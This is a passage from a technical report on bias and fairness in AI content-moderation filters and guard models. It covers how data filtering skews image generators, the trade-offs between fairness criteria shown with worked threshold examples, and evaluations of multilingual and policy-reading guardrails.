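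The captions show what the filters removed, and the paired models show that the removal changed the output. But the filters lowered the ratio of "woman" to "man" in the captions by only about 9%, which seems too little to explain why women almost disappeared from pictures of chief executives. The filters may have removed a larger share of women in business settings, or the generator may have exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI published no counts for those pictures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

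OpenAI responded by reweighting the remaining pictures. It trained a small classifier to guess whether a picture *x* came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, then weighted each picture by

*w*(*x*) = *P*(unfiltered | *x*) / *P*(filtered | *x*)

If the filter keeps a share *k*(*x*) of pictures like *x* and a share *K* of all pictures, this weight equals *K*/*k*(*x*). In OpenAI's example, half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and the filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. *K* is 0.375, so the weight is 0.75 for a cat and 1.5 for a dog. Each remaining dog counts twice as much as each remaining cat, which restores the original balance. OpenAI kept the classifier simple because a powerful one might have learned to copy the filter.

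With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found. But if a filter removes every picture of breastfeeding, *k* is zero and no such pictures remain to be weighted. The generator would still produce images of women as often as before, but it would have learned from a narrower range of pictures.

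### Tags and captions in web image collections

LAION, whose NSFW filter flagged so many ordinary photographs of women, instead tagged each of the 414 million captioned images in LAION-400M as "unlikely", "unsure" or "NSFW" and left users to decide what to remove. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) found that searches of the dataset for ordinary words such as "Latina", "Asian" and "aunty" returned pornography, and some returned images of rape.

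To check LAION's tags, they also selected pictures whose captions contained "Desi" (a word for South Asian people and culture), "Nun" or "Latina", then looked for sexual words in the caption or web address. The table shows how LAION had tagged the pictures that had a sexual word in either place.

| Caption word | Pictures with a sexual word | Tagged "unlikely" | Tagged "unsure" | Tagged "NSFW" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
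| Desi | 11,782 | 79% | 19% | 1% |
| Nun | 2,761 | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Latina | 10,658 | 38% | 54% | 9% |

Birhane and colleagues take this to mean that the tags are unreliable. The numbers are weaker evidence than the pictures they found, because their list of sexual words included "hot" and "adult". If the program matched parts of words, as a simple string search does, "hot" would also have matched "photo" and "hotel", and many of the "unlikely" tags would be correct.

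LAION also dropped any picture whose CLIP similarity to its caption was below 0.3. This step selects for accurate captions and isn't a safety filter, but it can also favour some kinds of content. Birhane and colleagues tried two captions on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28 and would have failed, while a caption calling her a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31 and would have passed. The second caption also mentions her smile and the colour of her suit, which may account for some of the difference.

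In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of filtering on CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. The standard filter keeps the 30% of image-caption pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. It excluded data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured Western countries over non-Western ones. Some of these groups were already scarce. If a group makes up 2% of a collection and the filter keeps 20% of its pictures instead of 30%, its share falls to 1.3%.

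Hong and colleagues inferred people's identities from captions and pictures, so some of their labels will be wrong. They also counted what the filter kept and removed but did not train a generator on the filtered data. CLIP's developers trained it on English captions, which may explain part of the Western advantage.

### Abuse in the data and narrower filters

Leaving web data unfiltered would harm some of the same people. Hong and colleagues cite an investigation that identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the successor to LAION-400M, and led to its withdrawal in December 2023. Birhane and colleagues found faked sexual images of female celebrities and images of rape, and the women in such pictures have no say in whether a model learns from them. Birhane and colleagues also warn that large models can memorise single training examples and might reproduce illegal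 ones. Hong and colleagues found that many pictures from sexually explicit sites remained in CommonPool after NSFW filtering. A broad filter can remove harmless pictures of women and still leave pornography in the data.

Developers have continued to filter, though their public accounts are dated. The DeepMind and Google reports that Hartmann and colleagues cite are from 2021 and 2024. According to Stranisci and colleagues, the recipe for Dolma, a text collection from 2024, includes a small classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, so Jigsaw's labels will outlast Perspective. These accounts don't show how the developers of 2026's leading models choose their data.

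Developers can find known illegal images with hashes, a much narrower method than a classifier. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a picture that can be checked against a list of known ones. The LAION-5B investigation relied partly on this method. A hash match doesn't depend on a person's sex or skin tone, but it can't find new material.

There is less evidence on narrower classifiers. In the DeepMind experiment, the mildest filter removed 15% of pages and achieved more than half of the strictest filter's reduction in toxic output after harmless prompts. It raised the loss on the least toxic pages by only 0.03, compared with 0.17 for the strictest. But it was a milder version of the same broad filter and did not target particular harms.

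OpenAI tried the second approach for DALL·E 3 in 2023. It loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. OpenAI says this gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but it published no figures for either.

An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew suggestive pictures, especially of women, in response to innocent prompts. OpenAI does not say whether the looser training filters contributed. It built a new raciness filter for the outputs, using training labels that came partly from other filters. OpenAI first labelled pictures by whether a text moderation service had flagged their prompts, then corrected the labels with raciness scores from a Microsoft service. It chose the threshold for those scores by checking 1,024 pictures by hand.

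The correction lowered the overall false positive rate on one test from 16.9% to 9.6%. But the service was probably the same one that rated two women in underwear far racier than two men, or one closely related to it. OpenAI reported no error rates by gender for the new filter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it learned the same bias.

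## Equal error rates and overall recall

Even if OpenAI had published its new filter's error rates for women and men, people could still have disagreed about which rates should match. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a fair classifier, mostly with loans, court decisions and medical tests in mind. A filter usually can't satisfy all of them, and meeting one can let more harmful content through.

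### Equalised odds, equal opportunity and calibration

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds, which requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. For a filter and two groups, A and B, this means

*P*(blocked | harmful, A) = *P*(blocked | harmful, B)

*P*(blocked | harmless, A) = *P*(blocked | harmless, B)

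This is the strict form of error-rate parity. A filter that made no mistakes would always pass.

Equal opportunity keeps only one of the two equations, the one for people who deserve the good outcome. In lending, this means everyone who would repay a loan has the same chance of getting one. For someone who posts, the good outcome is that a harmless post stays up, so equal opportunity would mean equal false positive rates. But *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) defines the term as equal recall, which matters more to the people a harmful post attacks. A claim that a filter offers "equal opportunity" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which rate is equal.

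Calibration concerns the score, not the decision to block. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if it implies the same probability in each group:

*P*(harmful | score = *s*, A) = *P*(harmful | score = *s*, B), for every *s*

A stricter version also requires this probability to equal *s*, so that 30% of the posts scoring 0.3 are harmful. Perspective's scores did not meet this requirement on British election tweets. Calibration matters most when a moderator reads the score, because if 0.3 corresponds to different probabilities of harm in the two groups, the moderator has a reason to treat the groups differently.

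Outsiders often can't check whether newer filters are well calibrated. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services in *POLY-GUARD*. They report that many of the commercial ones, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, return no explicit score. Some guard models return probabilities, but the researchers saw no clear evidence that these are calibrated.

### Why the criteria conflict

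In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions for a score: it is calibrated in the strict sense within each group, the average score of harmful items is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of harmless items. They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same share of harmful items.

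A short calculation shows why. Let *π* be the share of a group's posts that are harmful, *x* the average score of its harmful posts and *y* the average score of its harmless ones. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to *π*, so

*π* = *πx* + (1 − *π*)*y*

which rearranges to

*y* / (1 − *x*) = *π* / (1 − *π*)

If both groups have the same *x* and *y*, the left side is the same for both, so the right side must be too. Groups with different shares of harmful posts can't satisfy this unless *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means every harmful post scores 1 and every harmless post scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of the two exceptions.

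Chouldechova found a similar conflict for decisions made with a threshold. With *q* for precision and *r* for recall,

false positive rate = [*π* / (1 − *π*)] × [(1 − *q*) / *q*] × *r*

If the base rate *π* differs between two groups, an imperfect classifier with equal precision in both must have unequal false positive rates, unequal recall or both. One example is COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal precision and equal recall, the false positive rate would have to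 be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

The ratio can be larger for filters, but the rates are often small. In *HateDay*, for example, 1.7% of the tweets from India were hateful, compared with 0.3% of those from Nigeria. A filter with equal precision and recall in the two countries would have a false positive rate almost six times as high in India. If precision and recall were both 50%, the filter would wrongly flag about 0.9% of harmless tweets in India and 0.15% in Nigeria.

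For a filter that blocks automatically, equal error rates are a more useful aim than equal precision. Wrongful blocks harm authors, and missed attacks harm their targets, whereas precision mainly matters to whoever reviews the flagged posts.

### One threshold for two groups

On a hypothetical platform, group A writes 90,000 posts and group B writes 10,000. In each group, 5% of the posts are harmful. The filter's scores for harmful and harmless posts each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful posts average 2 in both groups. Harmless posts average 0 in A but 0.5 in B, perhaps because the filter reacts to B's dialect.

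At a threshold of 1.5, recall is 69.1% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 6.7% in A and 15.9% in B. This gap is smaller than some that researchers have measured in real filters. The table shows the effect of raising B's threshold while leaving A's at 1.5.

| B's threshold | B's false positive rate | B's recall | B's harmless posts blocked | B's harmful posts missed | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
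| 1.5 | 15.9% | 69.1% | 1,507 | 154 | 69.1% |
| 1.7 | 11.5% | 61.8% | 1,093 | 191 | 68.4% |
| 1.92 | 7.8% | 53.2% | 739 | 234 | 67.6% |
| 2.0 | 6.7% | 50.0% | 635 | 250 | 67.2% |

A threshold of 2.0 equalises the false positive rates and prevents about 872 wrongful blocks, but the filter then misses about 96 more harmful posts. Recall in B falls by 19 percentage points, and half of B's harmful posts get through. Overall recall falls by only two points because B writes a tenth of the posts, so an operator who reported only overall recall would hide the larger drop in B.

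The threshold of 1.92 comes from calibration. A post that scores 1.5 has a 12.5% chance of being harmful if someone in A wrote it, but only a 7.1% chance if someone in B did. In B, a post has to score 1.92 to have a 12.5% chance. If the developer converted the scores into calibrated probabilities and used a single threshold of 12.5%, the false positive rates would be close, at 6.7% in A and 7.8% in B, but recall would be 69% in A and 53% in B. Calibration would spare B's authors most of the extra false positives, but the filter would miss more of the harmful posts in B, and those posts would hurt people.

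This conflict arises because the filter is worse at telling harmful from harmless posts in group B. The impossibility results don't explain it, because both groups have the same share of harmful posts. A score of 5% for every post would satisfy all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions here, although it would be useless as a filter.

All of these rates also depend on correct labels. Suppose annotators had wrongly labelled 900 of B's 1,507 blocked harmless posts as harmful. A tester would measure a false positive rate of 7.1% for B (607 of 8,600) and a recall of 89%. The filter would seem to treat B's authors about as well as A's and to protect people in B better, but it would still be blocking 15.9% of B's harmless posts. Equalised odds can't reveal this error because it compares the filter's decisions only with the labels.

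### Why separate thresholds cannot equalise both rates

Each threshold gives a group one false positive rate and one recall. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the group's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic). Let *f* be the false positive rate and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The two curves are then

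A: recall = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*f*) + 2)

B: recall = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*f*) + 1.5)

The average harmful and harmless scores are 2 apart in A and 1.5 apart in B. Recall is therefore lower in B at every false positive rate, except when the filter blocks nothing or everything. At a false positive rate of 6.7%, recall is 69.1% in A and 50.0% in B. At 15.9%, it is 84.1% in A and 69.1% in B.

Hardt and colleagues show that thresholds alone can equalise both rates only where the groups' curves meet. Elsewhere, the operator has to randomise some decisions so that the better-served group does no better than the worse-served one. To bring A to B's rates of 6.7% and 50%, the operator could lower A's threshold to about 1.27 and then release a random 35% of the posts the filter catches. About 862 more harmful posts in A would get through. The number of wrongful blocks in A would stay the same, and so would B's error rates.

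The operator could instead bring A to B's original rates, 15.9% and 69.1%. This would wrongly block about 7,850 more of A's harmless posts without catching any more harmful ones.

A better classifier for B avoids this choice. If retraining lowered the average score of B's harmless posts from 0.5 to 0.25 and changed nothing else, the filter would wrongly block about 500 fewer of B's posts at the original threshold, with no loss of recall. If the average fell to 0, both rates would match A's, and the operator could keep a single threshold. One way to attempt this is to give extra weight to the worst-served group during training, which Kim and Choi tried on dialect prompts.

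Hardt and colleagues see the loss of performance under equalised odds as an advantage. The operator can't benefit from good performance on A until the filter performs as well on B, so it has a reason to collect better data about B. That incentive works only if somebody enforces the rule and the operator can afford to improve the filter. Until the operator improves it, more of A's harmful posts get through and nobody in B is better off.

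### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt and colleagues call this kind of result levelling down, which means making a better-served group worse off solely to close a gap, without helping anyone else. In their hypothetical example, a test for future lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first reclassify some Black patients whose risk is uncertain from low risk to high risk. This finds more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans, which is a reasonable trade-off. Eventually they can't raise recall for Black patients any further without too many false alarms, and a gap remains. They could close it by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low risk, but that would leave more white patients with undiagnosed cancer without helping any Black patients.

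Software can do this without anyone intending it. Many fairness methods search for the most accurate classifier that satisfies an equality rule, and changing the decisions the classifier is least sure about loses the least accuracy. Both groups have such decisions, so the most accurate solution usually raises the rate for one group and lowers it for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues reproduced the effect with standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also cite a study of image classifiers in which most fairness methods reduced the recall gap by lowering average recall for every group. The gap between groups alone would hide this, so a report on a filter should give both error rates for each group.

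Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an unfair advantage or puts pressure on an institution. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, for example, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until a dispute over the state's marriage law was resolved, and many supporters of same-sex marriage thought this helped their cause. A regulator could similarly keep a filter off the market until it worked for every group. This reasoning supports delaying a product but not deliberately running a worse one.

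Raising B's threshold to 2.0 spares B's members 872 wrongful blocks, so it isn't levelling down in this sense. The objection applies to the next step, when the operator lowers A's recall to 50% to match. That step could even hurt B, since some of the harmful posts A's members write may be attacks on B.

### Authors and targets in the same group

The change to B's threshold would give people in B more freedom to speak, but it could reduce their own safety as well as everybody else's. People who share a dialect or language often write mainly to each other, so many of the 96 additional harmful posts could be aimed at people in B. If 80% were, B would gain 872 harmless posts and receive about 77 more attacks.

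Existing services already fail some groups in both ways. Hartmann and colleagues found that most of the services they audited missed much of the hate against disabled people, a group that Google's service also heavily over-blocked. They also cite research in which disabled people responded to wrongful removals by censoring themselves or leaving a platform. Missed abuse can also drive people away.

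When filters over-block a group, its members may still want more moderation. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed how 16,221 people in the United States judged 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to want the same comment removed.

Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators, with one randomly chosen member deciding each comment, and measured how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. Under four realistic team compositions, perceived toxicity fell by 10.6% to 13.5% for Black users, the smallest reduction of any racial group. It fell by 9.3% to 11.4% for lesbian, gay and bisexual users, compared with 14% to 18% for other users. Even a team that matched the US population did not close these gaps. When Chen and Lee varied only the share of lesbian, gay and bisexual moderators, it had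 to exceed about 40% before lesbian, gay and bisexual users were as well protected as others.

These are simulations, and they cover any comments people found toxic, not only attacks on their own group. They don't show how Black users would weigh a wrongful block against a missed insult. But they make it unsafe to assume that a minority wants a higher threshold, especially if that minority already gets less protection than other groups.

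### Three ways to choose

Some people would prioritize recall where a single miss can do grave harm, as with child abuse images or credible threats. In the example, raising B's threshold prevents about nine wrongful blocks for every additional harmful post missed. Keeping the threshold at 1.5 makes sense for anyone who thinks missing one such post is worse than nine wrongful blocks.

An operator that puts recall first should apply the same standard to A and B. If it lowered A's threshold slightly from 1.5, it would wrongly block about seven more harmless posts for each additional harmful post it caught. The same change in B would wrongly block about 13. An operator that keeps both thresholds at 1.5 therefore accepts almost twice as many wrongful blocks in B for each additional harmful post caught. To accept 13 in A as well, it would have to lower A's threshold to about 1.19 and wrongly block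 11.8% of A's harmless posts. If it wouldn't do this to A, its largest group of users, it is giving less weight to B's speech rather than putting recall first, unless the harm in B is graver.

Those who put parity first argue that wrongful blocks accumulate. If the errors are independent, someone in B who writes ten harmless posts has an 82% chance of having at least one blocked at the single threshold, compared with 50% for someone in A. A person whose ordinary posts keep getting blocked may stop writing in their own dialect or leave. This argument is convincing for swearing and mild insults, where a missed post does little damage. It is much weaker for threats, because equal false positive rates would leave half of B's harmful posts in place.

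Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer minimum standards for every group, which they call minimum rate constraints. A regulator or operator sets the lowest acceptable performance, and no group's results may fall below it. Leveling down, which means making one group worse off to equalize results, never helps to meet such a standard.

A filter needs a standard for each kind of error. Suppose the rules require a recall of at least 60% and a false positive rate of no more than 12% in every group. Group A already meets both at a threshold of 1.5, and group B meets both at 1.7. If the limit on false positives were 10%, no threshold would work for group B, because reaching 60% recall requires a threshold of at most 1.75 and keeping false positives to 10% requires one of at least 1.78. The operator would have to improve the classifier, and making results worse for group A would not help.

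Minimum standards have drawbacks too. In tests on census data, Mittelstadt and colleagues found that such standards usually lost more accuracy than ordinary equality rules to reach the same degree of equality. They can also leave groups with unequal error rates. With B's threshold at 1.7, the filter still wrongly blocks 11.5% of B's harmless posts and 6.7% of A's, so B's authors could fairly say that the operator tolerates more mistakes about them.

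A standard also needs numerical thresholds, and many current filters would fail even moderate ones. Kang and colleagues tested 19 systems on rules for messaging and posting platforms such as Instagram and X, and only five caught at least 70% of the violations. Some of the systems were not built to enforce all of those rules, but a regulator that set a standard without such tests might choose one that no available product could meet.

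Minimum standards are still the best general rule of the three, because they limit both kinds of error and can require higher recall for more serious harms.

### When the filter has to guess the group

To apply group thresholds, a filter needs data on the author's group when it makes each decision. Lenders and hospitals may have that information on file, but a text filter usually receives only the text. Mittelstadt and colleagues' own method has the same problem, since in their demonstrations they met the minimum standards by setting a separate threshold for each group.

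Leaving group membership out of a filter's inputs doesn't make the filter neutral because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, other features can stand in for it. Dialect is one such feature, though Sap and colleagues found that inferred dialect was a poor guide to self-reported race.

Suppose a program identifies 80% of B's posts correctly but also assigns 5% of A's posts to B. Because A is so much larger, 4,500 of the 12,500 posts assigned to B, or 36%, would come from A. If these mistakes are unrelated to the filter's scores, applying the threshold of 2.0 to all 12,500 would leave false positive rates of 6.5% in A and 8.5% in B, a much smaller gap than with a single threshold. Compared with a single threshold, the filter would miss about 120 more harmful posts, instead of 96. An abuser in A could also imitate B's dialect to get the more lenient threshold.

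The guess might work better if the words that reveal the dialect are the same ones that raise the score. The filter would then correct how it scores those words without having to determine who the author is. Separate thresholds for each language are more practical, because software can usually recognise a language such as German from the text. But they can't help when an English prompt for an image generator gives no sign of the user's background.

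Most operators would have little help setting thresholds. Hartmann and colleagues found that all the services they audited except Perspective left customers to choose a threshold with little guidance. Google wrote in its documentation that customers "should not depend on" its confidence scores "for reliability or accuracy." If a service returns no score, customers can't set separate score thresholds for different groups.

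The law on group thresholds is less settled than the arithmetic. Group thresholds treat two posts with the same score differently because of who probably wrote them, and a law that requires identical treatment may forbid this even when the aim is to correct an error. Writing about levelling down rather than group thresholds, Mittelstadt and colleagues describe US equality law as focused on equal treatment and EU law as more concerned with people's actual opportunities. American courts have often accepted levelling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the Supreme Court upheld the closure. EU law is less accepting of levelling down, but it may still forbid a filter from setting thresholds by ethnicity.

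Guessing which group a writer belongs to creates a separate legal problem in Europe, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. An operator could avoid much of this problem by using group labels only in testing, with volunteers who state their own identity, and then retraining a single filter that applies the same rule to every post. The operator would still need consent and safeguards for the test data, but would not have to guess every writer's ethnicity.

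## Remedies tested on current filters

Separate thresholds, debiasing of identity terms, balanced retraining and more diverse raters are all meant to make a classifier apply one rule more evenly. Newer remedies give the filter information about other cultures, let the operator rewrite the rule, or send doubtful cases to a person. A convincing trial would show that over-blocking fell, that recall did not drop, and that both were true for the people the old filter served badly, but trials rarely report all three.

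### CultureGuard's adapted training data

Developers can get training data in a new language by translating English examples, but a joke about an American minority may mean little in India. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe how their team at NVIDIA moved such examples into another culture before translating them. They started with NVIDIA's English collection of labelled prompts and replies:

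1. A language model separated examples tied to a particular culture from general ones, such as a question about how to rob a house.
2. A second model rewrote the culture-specific examples in English for each target culture, changing names, places, food, clothing and festivals. A request for another joke about Jews became a request for another joke about Sardars, a word for Sikh men in India. Four language models then voted on whether each rewritten example was safe, and the team kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label.
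3. Google Translate put the examples into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai.
4. The program translated each example back into English and dropped it if its safety label had changed. Another model removed poor translations.

The team also added synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The final collection had 386,661 examples in nine languages, including English. The team used it to train the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

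The table gives F1 scores for harmful content, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average covers eight tests, including RTP-LX, which contains toxic prompts that people translated and annotated to test for culture-specific toxicity.

| Guard model | Average | RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|
| English training data only | 64.2 | 66.5 |
| With translated data | 81.7 | 90.4 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.8 | 89.9 |
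| With jailbreaks added | 83.1 | 90.0 |
| With further quality filtering | 84.2 | 91.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, a rival model | 83.1 | 87.0 |

Translation accounts for most of the improvement. Cultural adaptation added 1.1 points. About four-fifths of that gain came from two of the eight tests, and the score on RTP-LX fell by half a point. Joshi and colleagues conclude that cultural adaptation is important, but their results support training on more languages much more strongly.

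The vote in the second step may explain why adaptation helped so little. The team discarded any example whose label changed when it was moved to another culture, such as a harmless joke that became offensive or an offensive remark that became ordinary. The model could therefore learn local names for familiar harms from the data, but not where cultures disagree about what is harmful. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of harm categories may miss harms specific to one culture.

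The main results also don't show whether over-blocking fell, because they include no false positive rates. At least two of the tests consist of harmful prompts. With no harmless prompts to flag by mistake, precision is always 100%, and for recall *r*

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

A filter that blocked everything would score 100 on such a test.

The benefit reached languages outside the training data. In a separate comparison covering 17 languages, the F1 score on prompts rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, then only to 85.3 with twelve. Developers may therefore not need training data in every language, although NVIDIA ran all these tests itself and included no language from sub-Saharan Africa.

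### One request under two policies

CultureGuard applies the same harm categories everywhere. Some newer guard models instead read a policy that the operator supplies with each item. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced one such model, which anyone can download but which judges only text. *SafePyramid* (2026) describes another, DynaGuard, which takes a numbered list of rules and answers PASS or FAIL.

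OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with four parts: instructions for answering, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and a few examples close to the boundary. Suppose a user asks an image generator for "Himba women dancing at a wedding in traditional dress, bare-chested". A prompt filter could judge this invented request under two policies as follows:

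1. The operator writes a policy like Meta's published ban on visible female nipples, with the same exceptions, and tells the model to return 1 for a violation or 0 otherwise, with the number of the rule it applied.
2. The program sends the policy as a system message, which contains the operator's instructions, and the request as a user message.
3. The model compares the request with the policy. The women are bare-chested and no exception covers a wedding dance, so it should return 1, and the generator refuses.
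4. The operator adds an exception for non-sexual pictures of customary dress, with one example that qualifies and one that doesn't.
5. The program sends the same request with the new policy. The model should now apply the exception and return 0, and the generator draws the picture.

The model hasn't changed, so an operator could use both policies on the same day in different countries. A vision-language model could judge a finished image in the same way. But a photograph isn't labeled "Himba", so the model would have to rely on a caption or guess the community from clothing and body paint.

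The exception also needs exact wording. The guide warns against words such as "generally" and "usually", and "customary" is not much clearer. An operator could list the communities the exception covers, but the old rule would still apply to people from any community left off the list.

### How well policy-reading models follow a policy

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 46.3% accuracy for the larger model when it had to apply several policies at once. GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%. An item counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right, so a model that was 86% accurate on each of five policies would score about 47% if its errors were independent.

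OpenAI did not report moderation error rates by language or social group. It tested languages with translated exam questions, and the larger model's best scores were 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that this doesn't directly measure moderation, but a model that is worse at Yoruba will probably misclassify more Yoruba posts. The report's fairness test also used question answering, so it didn't test whether the model's moderation is culturally fair.

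Because gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run, OpenAI suggests using a small, fast classifier to choose which items it examines. If the system blocks only what both models flag and their errors are independent, then

recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

false positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

where *r* and *f* are each model's recall and false positive rate. The second model can correct wrongful flags, but it never sees the harm that the first one missed. If the small classifier catches 60% of abuse in Hindi, no change to the policy can raise the total above 60%.

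An independent trial, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave general vision-language models the policy of the social network Bluesky. The researchers labelled 1,000 randomly chosen posts and compared the models with Bluesky's moderation. The counts below are estimates from the published rates. Those rates fit a total of 24 harmful posts, but the paper also reports that 2.7% of the posts were harmful, which would be 27.

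| Moderator | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 15 | 19 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |

The best model caught about five times as many harmful posts as Bluesky's system, but it also blocked about 1.3% of harmless posts, while Bluesky's system blocked none. Because the F1 score combines the two changes, its increase doesn't show that over-blocking got worse.

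When the researchers supplemented short definitions with rules for applying each label, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%. Most of the added detail explained what each label covers and exempts, which is where an operator would put a cultural exception.

A model may fail to apply a written exception. When Gemma 4 labeled a post rude and Qwen3.5 labeled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Some guard models hardly respond to a new policy. Llama Guard scored 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from, and supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

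The main results don't show whether the wrongly flagged posts came disproportionately from any group. The researchers also tested 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets, and no model flagged any of them. This is reassuring about formal writing but gives little evidence about dialect.

### The same policy in English and Farsi

In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai tested whether the language of a policy affects a guardrail's verdict. The team wrote 30 scenarios about asylum, each in English and Farsi, and collected answers from three chatbots. Three guard models that take a written policy as input then judged all 180 answers, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi version with the same meaning.

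GPT-5-nano reversed its verdict on 10% to 21% of the answers, depending on the chatbot. Glider, which scores answers from 0 to 4, changed its score by at least two points on 36% to 53% of them. FlowJudge's scores rarely changed by that much, but nearly all of them were high, which may be the only reason they were consistent.

The human annotator, a Farsi speaker with experience of refugee issues, thought 7 of the 180 answers broke the policy. GPT-5-nano rejected 29 when the policy was written in English and 20 when it was written in Farsi. With the Farsi policy, it rejected fewer English answers (7 instead of 18) but slightly more Farsi answers (13 instead of 11). In this test, writing the policy in Farsi reduced over-blocking for English speakers but not for Farsi speakers.

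The test is small, and one person made all its human judgements. It measured the quality of advice as well as harm, so the rates may not carry over to a hate speech filter. But the reversals show that an operator who translates a policy needs to test the translation as if it were a new policy. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes a follow-up that will test whether guard models become more reliable in Farsi and Spanish when given tools, but Mozilla.ai has not yet published the results.

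### Graded verdicts and human review

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can label an item "controversial" when its safety depends on context or policy. This is more informative than a choice between safe and unsafe, but the operator still has to decide what to do with the item. Stranisci and colleagues found higher flag rates for transgender people, counting "controversial" as unsafe. If many of those flags were "controversial", an operator who let those items through would have seen a smaller gap, so the main figures don't show whether the extra label helps.

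*OpenGuardrails* (2025) criticises Qwen3Guard for offering only a "binary toggle", which can't be stricter about one category than another. The OpenGuardrails system lets the operator choose the categories and the threshold for every request. The developers say this helps companies meet different cultural standards, but their examples, a bank and a creative-writing platform, differ in business rather than culture. Adjustable settings make cultural fairness possible, but having them doesn't show that a filter is fair across cultures.

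With a graded verdict, an operator can also send uncertain cases to a person. On the hypothetical platform with groups A and B, a single threshold of 1.5 gave B a false positive rate of 15.9% and a recall of 69.1%. The operator could instead block posts scoring above 2 and have people review those between 1 and 2. The table shows the results for B.

| Reviewers' error rate | False positive rate | Recall |
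|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 84.1% |
| 20% | 11.5% | 77.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 67.1% |

Reviewers who are wrong a fifth of the time still improve both rates, but reviewers who guess make both worse than a single threshold would. The operator would have to review about 15,600 posts, made up of 25% of B's posts and 15% of A's, so B's authors would wait for a decision more often even if reviewers made no mistakes.

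The reviewers also need the right rule, which they lacked in the Himba cases. OpenAI's guide recommends manual review for ambiguous cases and describes it as especially helpful with regional or language differences, but this advice does not come from a trial. Meta's routing of Arabic posts by dialect likewise lacks published results.

Bluesky already combines software with human moderators, and the independent trial found that it had both labelled safe posts and missed harmful ones. In a sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled, the researchers judged 16% to be safe. Among 1,000 unlabelled posts chosen because they resembled the labelled ones, they judged 35% to be harmful. The researchers chose both samples deliberately, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary traffic. The percentages also don't separate the software's mistakes from the moderators'.

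Appeals might work better if users knew which rule had caused a block, and a model that reads a written policy can cite a rule. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented policy language, and in the Farsi test, guard models produced criticisms of statements that the answers did not contain. Operators should therefore check the model's explanation before sending it to a user.

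### Regional rules

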